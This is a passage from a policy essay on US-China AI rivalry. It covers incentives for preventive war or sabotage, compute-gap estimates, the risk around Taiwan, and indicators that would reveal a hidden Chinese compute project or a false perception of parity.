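If *p* is a half and a war between great powers would cost 0.4 of the stakes, war is worthwhile only if leaders are more than 80% sure that waiting means ruin. If sabotage costs 0.05 and protects their position equally well, the threshold falls to 10%. Sabotage would probably protect their position less well, but the gap between the thresholds is so large that sabotage is still the likelier response.

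Much depends on what leaders believe about AI. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push a state to attack before its rival gains AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes the paper as arguing that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. A briefing that persuades leaders to take AI seriously could therefore also make them more willing to attack.

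A widening compute gap adds to the pressure only if leaders expect it to keep widening. The ratio of US to Chinese compute falls between 2027 and 2030 in three of Rhodium Group's four scenarios. In the fourth, where Washington enforces strict controls and Chinese chip production grows slowly, it rises from 12 to 17. A Chinese government that is confident in its own chip industry should therefore prefer to wait. China has the strongest reason not to wait in the fourth scenario, which also gives the United States its largest lead.

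### China and Taiwan

This incentive would be most dangerous in Taiwan, because its factories make Nvidia's chips. A blockade or invasion could stop the growth of American compute, which would do more lasting damage than attacks on data centres. Delaney thinks that a war over Taiwan would also make Beijing more willing to consider strikes on American data centres. Some people in Chinese AI already suspect that they are losing ground, as Tang Jie of Z.ai said in January.

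But such a war would do little to close the gap in the short run. If American companies have three-quarters of the world's stock at the end of 2026, they have about 40 million H100-equivalents, and at a ratio of 8.1 China has 4.9 million. If the war stopped all new American chips for a year while Huawei repeated its 2026 output of 880,000, the ratio would fall only to 6.9. China would probably also lose the chips it rents abroad, at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the ratio would then rise to about 9. Without a war, Rhodium expects a ratio of 6 or 7 in 2027 if enforcement stays loose and 12 if it becomes strict. China would gain more from a longer stoppage, but it would have to sustain the conflict for years. Even if it captured the factories intact, it would need foreign machines and parts to run them.

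China's recent behaviour doesn't suggest urgency either. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 when Washington allowed its sale, accepting slower chips now in return for self-reliance later. According to Delaney, influential people in China are also more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) starts from Xi Jinping's September 2026 visit to the White House, where he discussed AI. Fear of catastrophic risks had put the subject at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). But a government may hold talks while preparing to fight, and public statements reveal little about how Chinese leaders weigh compute against other concerns. China's claim to Taiwan also predates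 the AI race by decades, so compute is at most an additional motive.

### Mistaking similar scores for equal power

Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, yet its developer, Moonshot, had too few chips to accept new subscribers. Someone who read only the ranking, which barely measures compute, could have concluded that the United States and China were nearly equal. A Chinese leader who believed this might take a risk in a crisis and then find that the United States could run many times as many AI agents. An American official who believed it might decide that the export controls had failed and lift them, giving up the compute lead.

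Several observations would expose the mistake. If China were close to parity in compute, its developers could keep sales open after a major release, have chips left for research after serving customers, and, in several cases, train very large models at once. National token counts are a poor check unless model sizes are also given. Cyber tests are more informative if they report how success rises with the token budget, because a government can then estimate how many hard tasks each country could attempt in a day. Sytsma recommends watching how fast deployment grows, how much income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from wider use.

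### Mistaking a compute gap for safety

A compute ratio of eight or ten doesn't rule out a Chinese surprise. Harithas, writing for CSIS, expects China to hide its largest clusters, for example in aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near the Three Gorges Dam, where heavy electricity use attracts no attention. This is physically plausible, since a smelter producing 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts and 100,000 B300s draw about 190. Harithas thinks Washington might learn of major Chinese advances only one or two years later. If so, a measured lag of six months would apply only to the models China chose to publish.

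No known case supports a delay that long. The usual example of a surprise is DeepSeek's R1, which officials from two American administrations said they had not expected. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) cites R1 as proof that chips and data centres are weak guides to progress. But DeepSeek had published V3, including its training cost, a month earlier, so American analysts could have anticipated much of R1 from public documents. A secret project would be harder to detect, especially if Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than American ones, as AI Frontiers claims.

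A concentrated project would still leave traces, because China has few idle chips. The government would have to take them from companies that already ration their services. The signs to look for differ from those that expose false parity:

| What to watch | Sign of a concentrated project |
|---|---|
| Commercial services | ByteDance or Alibaba cuts capacity for customers without a fall in demand or a new export rule |
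| Published models | A leading developer stops releasing its best models |
| Staff | Senior researchers from competing companies stop publishing at about the same time |
| Power and equipment | An industrial site buys cooling and network equipment that its stated business doesn't need |
| Chip market | Domestic prices rise although supply hasn't fallen |

Each sign has innocent explanations. A company may stop publishing models to protect its revenue, and the November rule could cause rationing and higher prices without any secret project. Several signs at once, from companies that normally compete, would be much stronger evidence of one.

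False alarms are dangerous too. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence and order sabotage. If each side fears that the other will make this error, each has a reason to strike first. Counting chips can't reveal their purpose, because the same chips can serve chatbots or automate research. Inspectors would have to see what the chips were running, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Without an agreement on inspections, governments must rely on spies, and a spy who can see what the chips are running can probably also steal the model.
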